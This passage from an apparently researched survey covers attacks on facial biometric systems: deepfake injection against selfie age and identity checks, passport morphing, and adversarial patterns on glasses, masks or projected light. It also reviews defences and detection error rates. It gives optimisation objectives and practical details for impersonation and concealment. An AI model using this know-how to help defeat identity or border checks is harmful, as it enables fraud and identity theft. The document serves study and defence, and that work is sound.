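In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) tested ten commercial services that estimate a user's age from a selfie for adult websites. Showing the camera a screen fooled five of the services, while two injection routes fooled nine and seven. No service withstood everything they tried.

These are counts of services bypassed at least once, so they do not show how likely a single attempt is to work. An age check also has no particular face to match, so the attacker needs only somebody who looks old enough. Two providers detected the injection attempt when they compared a selfie with an identity document but were vulnerable in other checks, so they evidently had a defence that they did not use everywhere.

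Fraudsters also use deepfakes against identity checks. Spanish police arrested a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). He wanted digital certificates, which allow the holder to sign documents with legal effect. His face-changing software briefly failed and revealed his own face.

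Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) describes how a man in the Netherlands opened accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, doctoring pictures of his own face to get past the bank's selfie check. He took some of the identity documents from social media and got others by advertising a flat and asking interested people for copies. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) puts the number of accounts at 47 and reports that criminals used them for crimes including bank-helpdesk fraud. Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that the court sentenced him in June to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000. The case is firm evidence that doctored selfies have been used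 against a bank's check, but weaker evidence of injection, because such images can also be shown to the camera on a screen.

Attackers no longer need to build everything themselves. *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, August 2026) reports that researchers at the news site Cybernews found a toolkit for Android phones that makes fake photographs and videos look like a live camera feed during an identity check. The toolkit reduces the skill an attacker needs, though its existence doesn't show how often it succeeds.

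### Checking the app and the device

One defence is to block the app from running on a device that somebody has tampered with. The app can look for signs that the user has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, or that the app is running in a program that imitates a phone on a computer. Many phones can also provide stronger evidence through attestation, in which protected hardware signs a statement about the state of the operating system and the app. The service checks the signature on its own server, where the attacker can't alter the result.

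Checks inside the app run on the attacker's device, so someone who controls the device may be able to change the information those checks receive. Developers also disguise their code to make it harder to study, which the draft standard classes as a way of wasting the attacker's time. Attestation is harder to forge, but it verifies only the software. An unmodified phone will pass it even while filming a deepfake on a screen, so the service still needs PAD. A strict attestation policy also rejects honest customers whose phones are old or modified for innocent reasons.

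### Signing the video

In signed capture, the device uses a secret key to compute a cryptographic signature from the video, then attaches it to the video. If anyone changes the video on the way to the server, the signature no longer matches. Including the time and a random number chosen by the server in the signed data prevents an attacker from reusing an old signed video. Encryption keeps others from reading the video in transit.

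A signature protects the video only from the point where it is signed. If an attacker replaces the pictures before they reach the app, the app will put a valid signature on a fake. Signing inside the camera would close that gap, but every customer would then need a camera with its own protected key, and the service would need a way to recognise all those cameras. Such a camera would also still sign a video of someone wearing a mask.

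### Detecting software cameras

A service can also try to tell whether the camera is real. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, tested this for the identity company Verigram. Their web page sends the camera instructions to change its picture size and frame rate, then records the settings it reports, the settings it actually uses and how long the change takes. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, whereas a software camera often responds almost at once or reports a change that it hasn't made. The camera's name is much less useful, because 2,078 of the 2,812 attack sessions had no identifiable name.

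No single answer separates the two kinds of camera, so the researchers trained a model on the combined answers from those attacks and 30,000 genuine sessions. The table shows the model's trade-off.

| Attacks missed (APCER) | Real users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Only the first setting is usable, and it still raises many false alarms. If 100 of a service's 10,000 sessions are attacks, the detector catches 90 of them but also flags about 1,445 of the 9,900 real users, so roughly one alarm in 17 is correct. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest using it as one layer among several, which is sensible if an alarm leads to a further check rather than a refusal. They also found that more training data improved the results. But the method detects only false cameras, so it misses an attacker who leaves the real camera in place and overwrites its pictures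 afterwards.

### Why a browser gives weaker guarantees than an app

Verigram's researchers had to check the camera indirectly because their system runs in a web browser. Browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the computer to protect users from malicious sites, so an identity service cannot inspect the operating system or the camera's driver. The page receives video from whatever the computer presents as a camera, and the service has few ways to identify the source.

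A phone app can do more than a website to guard against injection. It can request attestation, control the camera more closely, read the motion sensors and, on some phones, obtain the raw image before the phone processes it. According to the draft standard, injection is also harder on a phone, where it may require altering the phone's system and taking the app apart, than on a computer, where many ready-made programs can imitate a camera. The Android toolkit makes injection on a phone easier, but it is still harder than on a computer. A service that offers both an app and a website gains little from the app's stronger protection if attackers can choose the website.

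### Unpredictable challenges

A random challenge is meant to make prepared material useless. If a service asks for a left turn and a right turn in random order, there are only two possible sequences, and an attacker with one prepared video will have the right one half the time. Choosing three different actions from a list of six, in random order, gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences. The draft standard suggests more than a hundred. It also requires the server to choose the sequence and encrypt it, because an attacker who controls the phone could otherwise read the challenge early or change it.

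However, the 120 sequences contain only six different actions. An attacker with a clip of each action could assemble any sequence, which is why the missing continuity check mattered so much in the 2022 tests. A live face swap doesn't need clips, so the challenge has to force the face-swapping software into mistakes that a detector can identify.

In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. Six volunteers completed 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 behind a real-time face swap, for which they used two swapping programs and 24 borrowed identities. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed at least five random actions. An existing deepfake detector that had never been trained on either program's output scored the video.

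The results use a measure called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen genuine session. A value of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged the scores over all the actions. Some of that gain may come simply from watching for longer, because the separate actions did much less well:

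| Action | AUC, first program | AUC, second program |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With only six volunteers, none of the individual improvements is statistically clear. The only clear difference is that covering the face made the second program harder to detect. This is probably because the researchers had switched on a feature designed to handle hands and other objects in front of the face, though they did not repeat the test with it off. A challenge that exposed older software may therefore be unreliable now.

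The attackers also took longer to satisfy each challenge, with a median of 4.0 seconds using one program and 3.6 using the other, compared with 3.1 for genuine users. The difference is real but too small to distinguish an attacker from a genuine user by itself, and a faster computer might shrink it.

The complete system missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11.1 per cent. With so few sessions, the true rejection rate could be between about 3 and 26 per cent from chance alone. Firc and colleagues also excluded sessions in which the user ran out of time and did not count them, so more real users may have failed than the figure suggests.

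Other challenges need no action from the user. The screen can flash a random series of colours while the software checks that the face reflects them in the right order. In the age-check tests, two services used such flashes, which stopped pre-recorded video on one injection route. Both still failed on the other route, where the experimenters controlled the live stream.

The phone's movement offers another clue, since a hand is never quite still. Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026), in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, recorded the motion sensors during 375 genuine selfies by 30 people, then tested 35 stand-ins for attacks. Their two best detectors caught every case in which the phone lay still. Overall, though, one accepted 32 per cent of the stand-ins while rejecting 2.4 per cent of genuine selfies, and the other accepted 43.8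 per cent and rejected no genuine ones. The researchers injected no video, and they acknowledge that an attacker who holds a tampered phone normally will produce genuine motion.

### Forensic analysis of the video

A forensic detector looks for marks of synthesis, such as flicker, a blurred boundary around the face or features that shift when the head turns, regardless of how the video arrived. Live fakes tend to contain more of these marks, because the software has only a fraction of a second for each frame and the attacker can't correct it afterwards. The Spanish suspect's glitch was an extreme example. Identity checks also have an advantage over most deepfake detection, because the service already holds a trusted picture of the customer. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* proposes a detector that uses both this registered photograph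 and the video.

How well such detectors recognise unfamiliar fakes is much less certain. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy and open-source detectors did far worse than on older collections. These clips differ from identity checks because their makers had time to polish them and nobody could ask the person shown to turn their head. Firc and colleagues' result of 0.988 suggests that a detector can do better when it controls the conditions, but it comes from two programs and six people.

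Forensic analysis cannot detect a stolen video by looking for signs of synthesis, because the footage is real. A random challenge is a much better defence against it, provided the service also checks that the response is continuous. Forensic analysis is more useful against a live face swap, which can follow the challenge's instructions but has to generate every frame in real time. If a service combines the two defences, the attacker needs a fake that responds immediately and shows no detectable signs of synthesis, and improvements in face-swapping software are making that easier to produce.

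## How can one passport photograph match two people?

In a morphing attack, somebody applies for a passport with a photograph blended from two people. This happens months or years before the face recognition check, whereas attackers use photographs, masks and injected video during the check. The passport is genuine, and the traveller later shows the camera their own face.

The scheme needs an accomplice who can get a passport and a second person who wants to travel on it. In *NIST Symposium*, Grother, Ngan and Watson describe how this could work in the United States, where applicants could send a printed photograph by post. The accomplice applies in their own name and encloses the morph. The passport office scans the print, an official judges it a fair likeness of the applicant, and the office issues the passport. The accomplice then gives it to the second person, whose face also matches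 the photograph.

In 2018 a member of a German activist group obtained a passport this way, with a photograph that included the face of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* describes a more serious case from 2020, in which several passengers on one flight got through automated gates with morphed passports before a Polish border guard noticed one of them. They paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros and hoped to claim refugee status in Canada. Grother and colleagues put the total at over 40 cases in Slovenia since 2020 and over 1,000 across the EU. Nobody knows how many more there are. According to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work.

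### The midpoint between two faces

Suppose the accomplice's embedding is (1, 0) and the second person's is (0, 1). These arrows are at right angles, which is typical of strangers, so their cosine similarity is 0 and neither person could use the other's ordinary passport. An arrow halfway between them points towards (1, 1), which has length √2, so its cosine similarity to each person's embedding is 1/√2, or 0.71, far above the threshold of 0.30.

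Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, give the general rule. For two embeddings of length 1, separated by an angle θ, the midpoint and its similarity to each are

$$z^*=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\lVert z_1+z_2\rVert},\qquad s(z^*,z_1)=s(z^*,z_2)=\cos\frac{\theta}{2}$$

The midpoint between two people's embeddings makes the lower of their two match scores as high as possible. People who look alike have embeddings that are closer together, so each scores higher against the midpoint. If the embeddings were 70 degrees apart, each person would score 0.82.

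A threshold of 0.30 accepts anything within about 73 degrees, and the midpoint is only 45 degrees from each person, so an image could miss the midpoint by 27 degrees in any direction and still match both. A threshold above 0.71 would stop even a perfect morph of two strangers, but it would also stop many honest travellers. In Dai and colleagues' stricter test, a threshold of 0.527 already rejected 19 per cent of genuine pairs.

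### Why real morphs fall short

The midpoint between the two embeddings is a list of numbers, which can't be used as a passport photograph. A recognition network turns pictures into embeddings but does not run in reverse, so *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) calls the ideal embedding a theoretical construct. Averaging two photographs doesn't average their embeddings either, because the network responds to combinations of features rather than to each pixel separately.

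A second network can be trained to draw a face from an embedding, but the picture also has to satisfy human officials. Colbois and colleagues tried two versions. The more accurate one produced images that matched both people over 90 per cent of the time on the matcher it was built for, but the images were blurry outside the face. The realistic version produced images that matched both people 40 to 50 per cent of the time.

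Each matcher also has its own embeddings, so it has its own midpoint. An attacker rarely knows which matcher a border gate uses. Kelly and colleagues designed images to lie close to the midpoint of one matcher, MobileFaceNet, then tested them on two others alongside ordinary morphs. They used 506 pairs of similar-looking people and set each matcher's threshold to keep the false match rate (FMR) below 0.1 per cent. The table gives the share of morphs that matched both contributors.

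| Matcher | Blended landmarks | Generative adversarial network | Computed for MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 97.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| ArcFace | 85.4% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| VGG16 | 63.0% | 65.0% | 43.1% |

The exact midpoint embedding would have matched both people every time on all three matchers. The computed images came close only on the matcher they were made for, and did worse than ordinary morphs on the others.

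### Three ways of making a morph

The oldest method edits the pictures directly. Software finds matching landmarks on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, shifts each face towards an average shape and blends the colours. Because the two heads never line up perfectly, the result often has ghostly shadows around the hair, nostrils and pupils.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) draws a new face instead. During training, one network learns to produce faces that pass as photographs, while a second learns to tell them apart from real ones. Once trained, the first network can turn a list of numbers into a face, and mixing the lists for two people produces a face with features of both. This avoids the double outlines, but *StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) notes that such morphs can look washed out or grainy.

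Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. For a morph, a mixture of the two identities guides those steps. The diffusion morphs that Kabbani and colleagues made had a more consistent advantage over older morphs in looking clean than in fooling matchers. On one collection, their average sharpness score was 96.5, against 95.7 for the genuine photographs and 19.7 for one landmark method. Across four matchers and three attempts on each, they were slightly worse than older morphs at fooling matchers on one of the two collections. On the other, they did better when a morph had to fool several matchers.

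Better matchers have not solved the problem. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that leading developers have cut their miss rates markedly over seven years, but their matchers are little, if any, less vulnerable to morphs. Much the same training helps a matcher recognise someone in a poor or old photograph and in a blend of their face with someone else's. NIST hopes work on twins will provide the remedy, since a matcher that could tell twins apart would have to reject faces that are merely very similar.

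### Looking for traces in one photograph

Passport officials are a poor final check against morphed photographs. In a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented in May 2026, untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Teaching them about morphing improved the result by only 10 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

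Single-image detection software can examine the submitted photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or unnatural patterns in the fine detail. It suits a first passport application, where the office may have no other picture of the applicant. In NIST's tests, the best results reach 100 per cent detection with 1 per cent false alarms when the detector has trained on morphs from the same software. NIST reported in August 2025 that detection can fall to well below 40 per cent on morphs from unfamiliar software.

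Early detectors had the same weakness. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) tested them at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and found that they generally missed more than 88 per cent of morphs. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5 per cent of one set, but the morphs in that set were made with techniques developed at the same university.

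The accuracy of newer detectors still varies widely between morphing methods. Researchers usually compare detectors by equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the share of morphs a detector misses equals the share of genuine photographs it wrongly flags. *FD-MAD* (2026) compiles results in which a detector called Inception-MAD had an equal error rate of 0 on morphs from one landmark tool, 18 per cent on morphs from another and 5.3 per cent on diffusion morphs. The detector therefore did worse on an older technique than on diffusion morphs, which Kiran Raja, one of the researchers behind *StableMorph*, considers the hardest to detect. Accuracy seems to depend more on which features a detector has learned to detect than on how new the morphing method is.

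One possible remedy is to start from a large model that has already learned from many kinds of images. *XSA-MAD* (Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model that links pictures with text, using written descriptions of how morphs go wrong in identity, geometry, texture and consistency. After training on a separate collection, the adapted model reached an equal error rate of 2.92 per cent on GAN morphs. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from adapting general-purpose models.

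### What printing and scanning does

*XSA-MAD* used MAD22, a standard collection of digital files. But many passport offices receive photographs on paper, and printing and scanning replace the fine detail of the file with dots of ink and scanner noise. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, printed MAD22's 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs and scanned them back in. They then ran eight detectors, trained only on digital images, on the scans.

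Printing and scanning the photographs raised the detectors' average equal error rate from 11.00 to 41.85 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The rate for the detector from *FD-MAD* rose from 5.10 to 77.51 per cent, because it tended to give genuine prints more suspicious scores than morphed ones. A second scanner gave the same pattern, and doubling the scanning resolution made little difference. The printed morphs still fooled four face recognition systems. These systems depend on the arrangement of the face, which survives printing, but the detectors may depend on detail that is lost.

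The exact figures are based on only 204 genuine photographs and one printer. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that training on printed images improves detectors, so the collapse is not inevitable. But an office that accepts paper photographs can't rely on an error rate measured on digital files.

### Comparing the passport with a live face

Differential detection uses a second photograph that the authorities know to be genuine, usually one from the camera at the border, so it can look for a mismatch in identity and rely less on flaws in the passport picture. A morph at the midpoint scores 0.71 against the traveller, while a good photograph of that traveller might score 0.89, as in the border-gate example. Both scores pass the matcher, but the lower one is a clue that the passport picture is a morph.

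A low match score is a weak clue by itself, because ageing, injury or a poor camera also lowers an honest traveller's score. Detectors therefore analyse how the embeddings of the passport photograph and the live face differ, or try to subtract the live face from the photograph and reconstruct whoever else is in it. The second technique is called demorphing, and NIST has added a test of it.

*Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) uses morphing to detect morphs. The method blends the passport photograph with the live one and measures how much closer the blend is to the live face. If the passport photograph is a midpoint morph, it starts 45 degrees from the traveller's face. An ideal second blend would halve that angle to 22.5 degrees, raising the score from 0.71 to 0.92. A genuine pair that starts at 0.89 has less room to improve and would rise only to 0.97.

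In this idealised case the rise depends entirely on the starting score, so the rise adds no information. Any benefit must come from the ways real morphs and real blending differ from the ideal. Jin and colleagues tested the method on two collections and found that it separated morphs from genuine photographs across several morphing methods and matchers, without any training on morphs.

Differential detectors are better at catching unfamiliar morphs. In NIST's 2025 figures, the best caught 72 to 90 per cent of morphs, whether the morphing software was public or secret. In the May 2026 update, one of the leading algorithms caught about 72 per cent, with one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs.

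That false alarm rate is a serious obstacle at a busy border. If 10 of 100,000 travellers carried morphed passports, the detector would catch about 7 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest people, so only one alarm in 140 would be correct. Mei Ngan, who runs the NIST tests, suggests first running detectors in the background, so staff can investigate flagged cases later without stopping anyone at the gate. NIST's *FATE MORPH* ranks detectors at a stricter setting of three false alarms per thousand, which would still produce about 300 false alarms in this example.

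### NIST's advice to passport offices

In their 2025 guidance, Ngan and Grother advise organisations to set a detector's threshold according to their own risk and staffing. An office that expects few morphs can choose a strict setting that raises only as many alarms as its staff can investigate each day. A service that enrols people remotely faces more risk, so it might accept more false alarms and send anyone flagged to be photographed in person.

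They also recommend combining several checks. When someone renews a passport, the office can compare the new photograph with the applicant's earlier ones, using both a matcher and a differential detector. It can also search its whole database for matches to the new photograph. A genuine photograph should match the applicant's old pictures with very high scores, whereas a morph should score lower and may also match the second contributor under another name.

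After an alarm, staff can look for blending flaws, check the file's metadata to see when it was made and with what software, or check whether scars, moles and ears match between photographs. At a border, they can take a better live picture and compare again. Some passports also hold fingerprints or iris images, which are harder to falsify because officials usually collect them in person.

### Taking the photograph at the office

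The most effective measure is to stop accepting photographs from applicants. With live enrolment, an official watches as the applicant is photographed with the office's own camera, and the picture goes straight into the application. The applicant never has a file or a print to alter, so the measure works however good the morphing software is, and whether or not any detector has been trained on its output.

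Norway and Sweden had adopted live enrolment by about 2024, and Germany planned to follow in 2025. The drawback is that some applicants live far from an office. Ngan and Grother suggest using trained and vetted photographers, at post offices or town halls for example, who send pictures directly and securely to the issuing agency. An unattended photo booth is less trustworthy, because somebody could hold up a tablet showing a morph. The booth needs presentation attack detection (PAD) and protection against tampering, and it could also be tested against an optical blend such as the Ghost Attack.

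Live enrolment also does nothing about morphs already in passports. If a country's passports are valid for ten years and it stops accepting applicants' photographs in 2026, some of its passports could still contain morphs in 2036. Its border gates will also still receive passports from countries that accept applicants' photographs.

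## How can a computed pattern make the system see someone else?

Software works out which colours in which places will move the network's embedding in the desired direction. The resulting pattern may look like faint noise, gaudy spectacles or stripes of face paint. Unlike a morph, which matches two people because it contains features of both, the pattern need not contain anything that a person would recognise as the target's face.

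### The attacker's objective

Suppose the attacker has a picture *x* of their own face and a photograph *y* of the target. With *f* as the embedding network and *s* as cosine similarity, an impersonator looks for a set of changes, δ, that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; s\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(y)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

Here δ holds one change for each number in the image, and ε is the largest change allowed to any of them. Without that limit, the attacker could replace the image with the target's photograph, which would be an ordinary spoof.

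For concealment, the attacker compares the altered image with their own enrolled photograph and pushes the similarity down:

$$\min_{\delta}\; s\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_{\text{ref}})\big)\quad\text{with the same limit}$$

Concealment is usually easier than impersonation, because the embedding can move in any direction away from the attacker's original one, while an impersonator has to move it towards one particular person's. *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) tested both with small changes to image files, at thresholds set for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 per cent. Against ArcFace, concealment worked in 64.5 per cent of comparisons and impersonation in 24.3 per cent. Against two commercial matchers, concealment worked in 83.0 and 60.7 per cent, and impersonation in about 20 per cent.

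### Why tiny changes add up

A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels contains 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers, each usually between 0 and 255. To see why that matters, imagine a matcher much simpler than a real one, whose score is just a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{37632}\,x_{37632}$$

If every weight is either +0.00002 or −0.00002, changing one number by one level changes the score by 0.00002, too little to notice. In an ordinary photograph the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the attacker might score 0.05 against the target, well below the threshold of 0.30.

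Now the attacker raises every number with a positive weight by one level and lowers every number with a negative weight by one level. Each change adds 0.00002 to the score, so together they add about 37,632 × 0.00002 = 0.75. The score rises to 0.80, although no part of the picture has changed by more than one level in 255.

If the attacker kept the size of each change but chose its direction at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about √37,632 × 0.00002, or 0.004. A matcher can therefore tolerate random noise from a camera and still fail on a computed pattern that looks no worse.

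Over a small range of changes to the image, a real network behaves roughly like a weighted sum. The gradient takes the place of the weights and lists how fast the score would rise or fall if each number in the image changed slightly. In a white-box attack, the program computes the gradient exactly, uses it to change the image slightly, and then computes it again, because the gradient changes with the image.

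*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed that very small changes to an image can fool a real network. When the program could alter the whole face, every attempt at concealment and impersonation succeeded, and the average change to a pixel on the face was 1.7 levels.

One altered picture can match many people. In *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) allowed changes of up to 10 levels and tried to make a single image resemble as many strangers as possible. On the weakest of four networks, the image matched 99 per cent of the faces tested, including those of people not used to create it. On InsightFace, the most advanced of the four, it matched about 25 per cent. The thresholds were lax, since unaltered pictures already matched 5 to 8 per cent of strangers on those two networks. Even so, a 25 per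 cent match rate is a serious failure if someone enrols such an image.

### Patterns that work on another model

An attacker targeting a bank or a border gate usually has to compute the pattern on a substitute network and rely on it also working on the real one. This can work because networks trained for the same task come to depend on some of the same features of a face, but it fails if the pattern exploits a quirk that only the substitute has.

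In Deb and colleagues' experiments, a standard attack concealed people from FaceNet in 99.7 per cent of comparisons, but from one commercial matcher in only 1.5 per cent. Their own method reached 60.7 per cent on that matcher. They trained a second network to generate the changes while keeping the result looking like a natural photograph. Other researchers have restricted the pattern to shapes and colours found in faces. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from recognition software, reports that such restrictions systematically improve transfer to other recognition systems.

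The attack is also more likely to work if the substitute network resembles the target. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing five recognition systems, found that knowing the target network's architecture mattered significantly more than knowing its training data. An attacker who knows neither can compute the pattern on several networks at once, in the hope that a pattern that fools all of them will also fool the target.

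### From an image file to something a person can wear

A faint pattern spread over a whole face can reach the matcher only in an image file, through an injection attack or an uploaded photograph, because printing would obscure it. When Sharif and colleagues printed patterns and scanned them back in, the pixel values were off by an average of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times the average change of 1.7 levels that had been enough to fool the network.

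A wearable pattern has to be much stronger, and it has to fit on something a person could plausibly wear. The eyeglass frames used by Sharif and colleagues covered about 6.5 per cent of the image. In the simple matcher above, the attacker could then alter only about 2,450 of the 37,632 numbers, so each would have to change by about 15 levels to have the same effect. The attacker is therefore limited in where the changes can go rather than in how large each one can be. The pattern is plainly visible, and the attacker hopes it will pass for decoration.

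Printing also limits the pattern's colours, because a printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can show and reproduces even those inaccurately. Sharif and colleagues photographed a printed palette to learn which colours were available, then added a penalty to the objective for colours that strayed from them. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera is unlikely to record accurately and which make the object look less natural.

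### Averaging over poses, lights and distances

Even a perfectly printed pattern may work in one photograph and fail in the next, because the pixel values reaching the network change when the wearer turns slightly, the light shifts, or the spectacles slip. The standard solution, called expectation over transformation, is to simulate many such conditions and search for a pattern that works well on average.

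Suppose there are two candidate patterns and three conditions: facing the camera, turned to the left, and in dim light. The first pattern scores 0.60 against the target when facing the camera but 0.05 in each of the other conditions, while the second scores 0.35 in all three. With a threshold of 0.30, the first passes only when facing the camera and the second passes every time. A program that tests only the frontal view will choose the first pattern, but one that averages the scores across all three conditions will choose the second, which averages 0.35 compared with 0.23 for the first.

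Written out in full, with the constraints from different studies combined, the impersonator's objective becomes

$$\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{KMN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s\Big(f_k\big(R(x_m,p,t_n)\big),\,f_k(y)\Big)\;-\;\alpha\,C(p)\;-\;\beta\,V(p)$$

The pattern *p* may occupy only the wearable region. *R* uses photograph *x<sub>m</sub>* to produce the picture that a camera would take of the wearer under condition *t<sub>n</sub>*. Each condition specifies the pose, light, distance and any slipping of the object. The sums run over *M* photographs of the wearer, *N* simulated conditions and *K* substitute networks. *C* penalises colours that will not print, *V* penalises abrupt changes, and α and β weight the two penalties. For concealment, the attacker replaces *y* with their own enrolled photograph and minimises the average similarity plus the penalties.

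Most studies use only some of these terms. The averages help only with the simulated conditions, and a high average does not guarantee that any particular attempt will pass.

### Rendering the pattern on a three-dimensional face

The simplest version of *R* pastes a flat pattern onto a flat photograph. This is acceptable for a small sticker seen from the front, but a real pattern wraps around the cheeks and nose. When the head turns, one side of the pattern narrows and disappears, and the shadows change.

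A three-dimensional renderer handles this by starting from the shape of the face and computing what the camera would see from each angle and in each light. To improve the pattern, however, the program also has to work backwards from the score to the paint. A differentiable renderer makes that possible, because for every point of the pattern it can calculate how each pixel of the finished picture would change if the colour at that point changed. The program then multiplies the two effects and adds them up:

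$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p_j}=\sum_i\frac{\partial s}{\partial I_i}\cdot\frac{\partial I_i}{\partial p_j}$$

*I<sub>i</sub>* is a pixel value in the rendered picture and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the colour at one point of the pattern. Suppose a point on the nose lies in half-shadow and affects one pixel, so brightening the paint by 10 levels brightens the pixel by 5. If each level at that pixel raises the score by 0.001, the change in the paint raises the score by 0.005. In a pose where the nose hides that point, the effect is zero, so only the other poses determine the point's colour.

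Lenses, sensors and the camera's image processing alter the picture again. Wei and colleagues conclude that patterns computed without modelling these steps lose much of their success on real cameras, and that modelling them reduces this loss.

### From eyeglass frames to projected light

Sharif and colleagues tested their printed frames in 2016 on three members of their own team. They knew the internal parameters of the two networks they attacked because they had trained both, one to choose among 10 known people and the other among 143. In earlier software tests, the frames achieved both aims in every attempt on these networks. When worn in front of a camera, they concealed the wearer's identity in 80 to 100 per cent of images, although one wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the networks.

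Impersonation was much less reliable and depended on who was impersonating whom. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.9 per cent of images, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in 16.1 per cent. When matches also had to meet a confidence threshold, those rates fell to 48.5 per cent and zero. The tests took place in a room with no outside windows, and the wearers stood at a fixed distance with neutral expressions. A network that must match every face to someone on a short list is also easier to mislead than a matcher that can reject every candidate.

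To make later frames look more ordinary, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, trained a network to generate the patterns. It learned what frames look like from a large collection of pictures of real glasses, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). Ibsen and colleagues report that even the least successful attempt at concealment fooled the face recognition network in 81 per cent of video frames, though the experiments were small.

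Researchers then moved to larger surfaces. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes stickers on eyeglasses or the forehead that confused an ArcFace model in the real world. A later method used ordinary decorative stickers and computed only their position and angle. It fooled FaceNet in 76.3 per cent of attempts and another network, SphereFace, in 72.9 per cent.

When face masks became common during the pandemic, a fabric mask could carry a large printed pattern without attracting much attention. One 2021 design lowered the average similarity between ArcFace embeddings by 0.554. A genuine pair that normally scored 0.80 would fall to about 0.25, below the threshold of 0.30. In a test with surveillance cameras, the system recognised the wearers only 3.34 per cent of the time. Any mask hides half the face, so isolating the pattern's effect requires a comparison with an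 ordinary mask. A matcher built to recognise people in masks might also resist the attack better.

Textured 3D meshes combine a computed pattern with a computed shape. AT3D, a 2023 method, adjusts a few dozen or a few hundred overall features of a face model instead of every point on its surface, and the attacker wears the 3D-printed result. Wei and colleagues report that in physical tests it evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phone systems and two access control systems. This shows that the threat extends to finished products, but the number of systems fooled doesn't show how many attempts each one took.

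An attacker can apply a pattern with light instead of printing it. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used infrared light, which bystanders cannot see but many cameras record. In over 70 per cent of cases, the researchers found a pattern that infrared lamps could produce. This success rate does not measure how often attempts in front of a camera succeeded. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) used a projector to cast visible patterns onto the attacker's face. After calibrating the projector once, the attacker could target different enrolled people. ProjAttacker (2025) also models how skin reflects the projected light and how the camera processes the picture.

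For the Ghost Attack, Fitzsimmons and Czajka projected an unaltered photograph instead of a computed pattern, so they needed no access to any model.

### AdvColor: a printed photograph under coloured light

AdvColor is the simplest computed attack of this kind, with only three numbers to find: the amounts of red, green and blue in a lamp's light. The attacker holds a printed photograph of the target in front of the camera and lights it with the computed colour. The print supplies the likeness, and the colour is meant to fool presentation attack detection (PAD). In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the attack on a pipeline consisting of a PAD network called CDCN++, an image quality check and a matcher.

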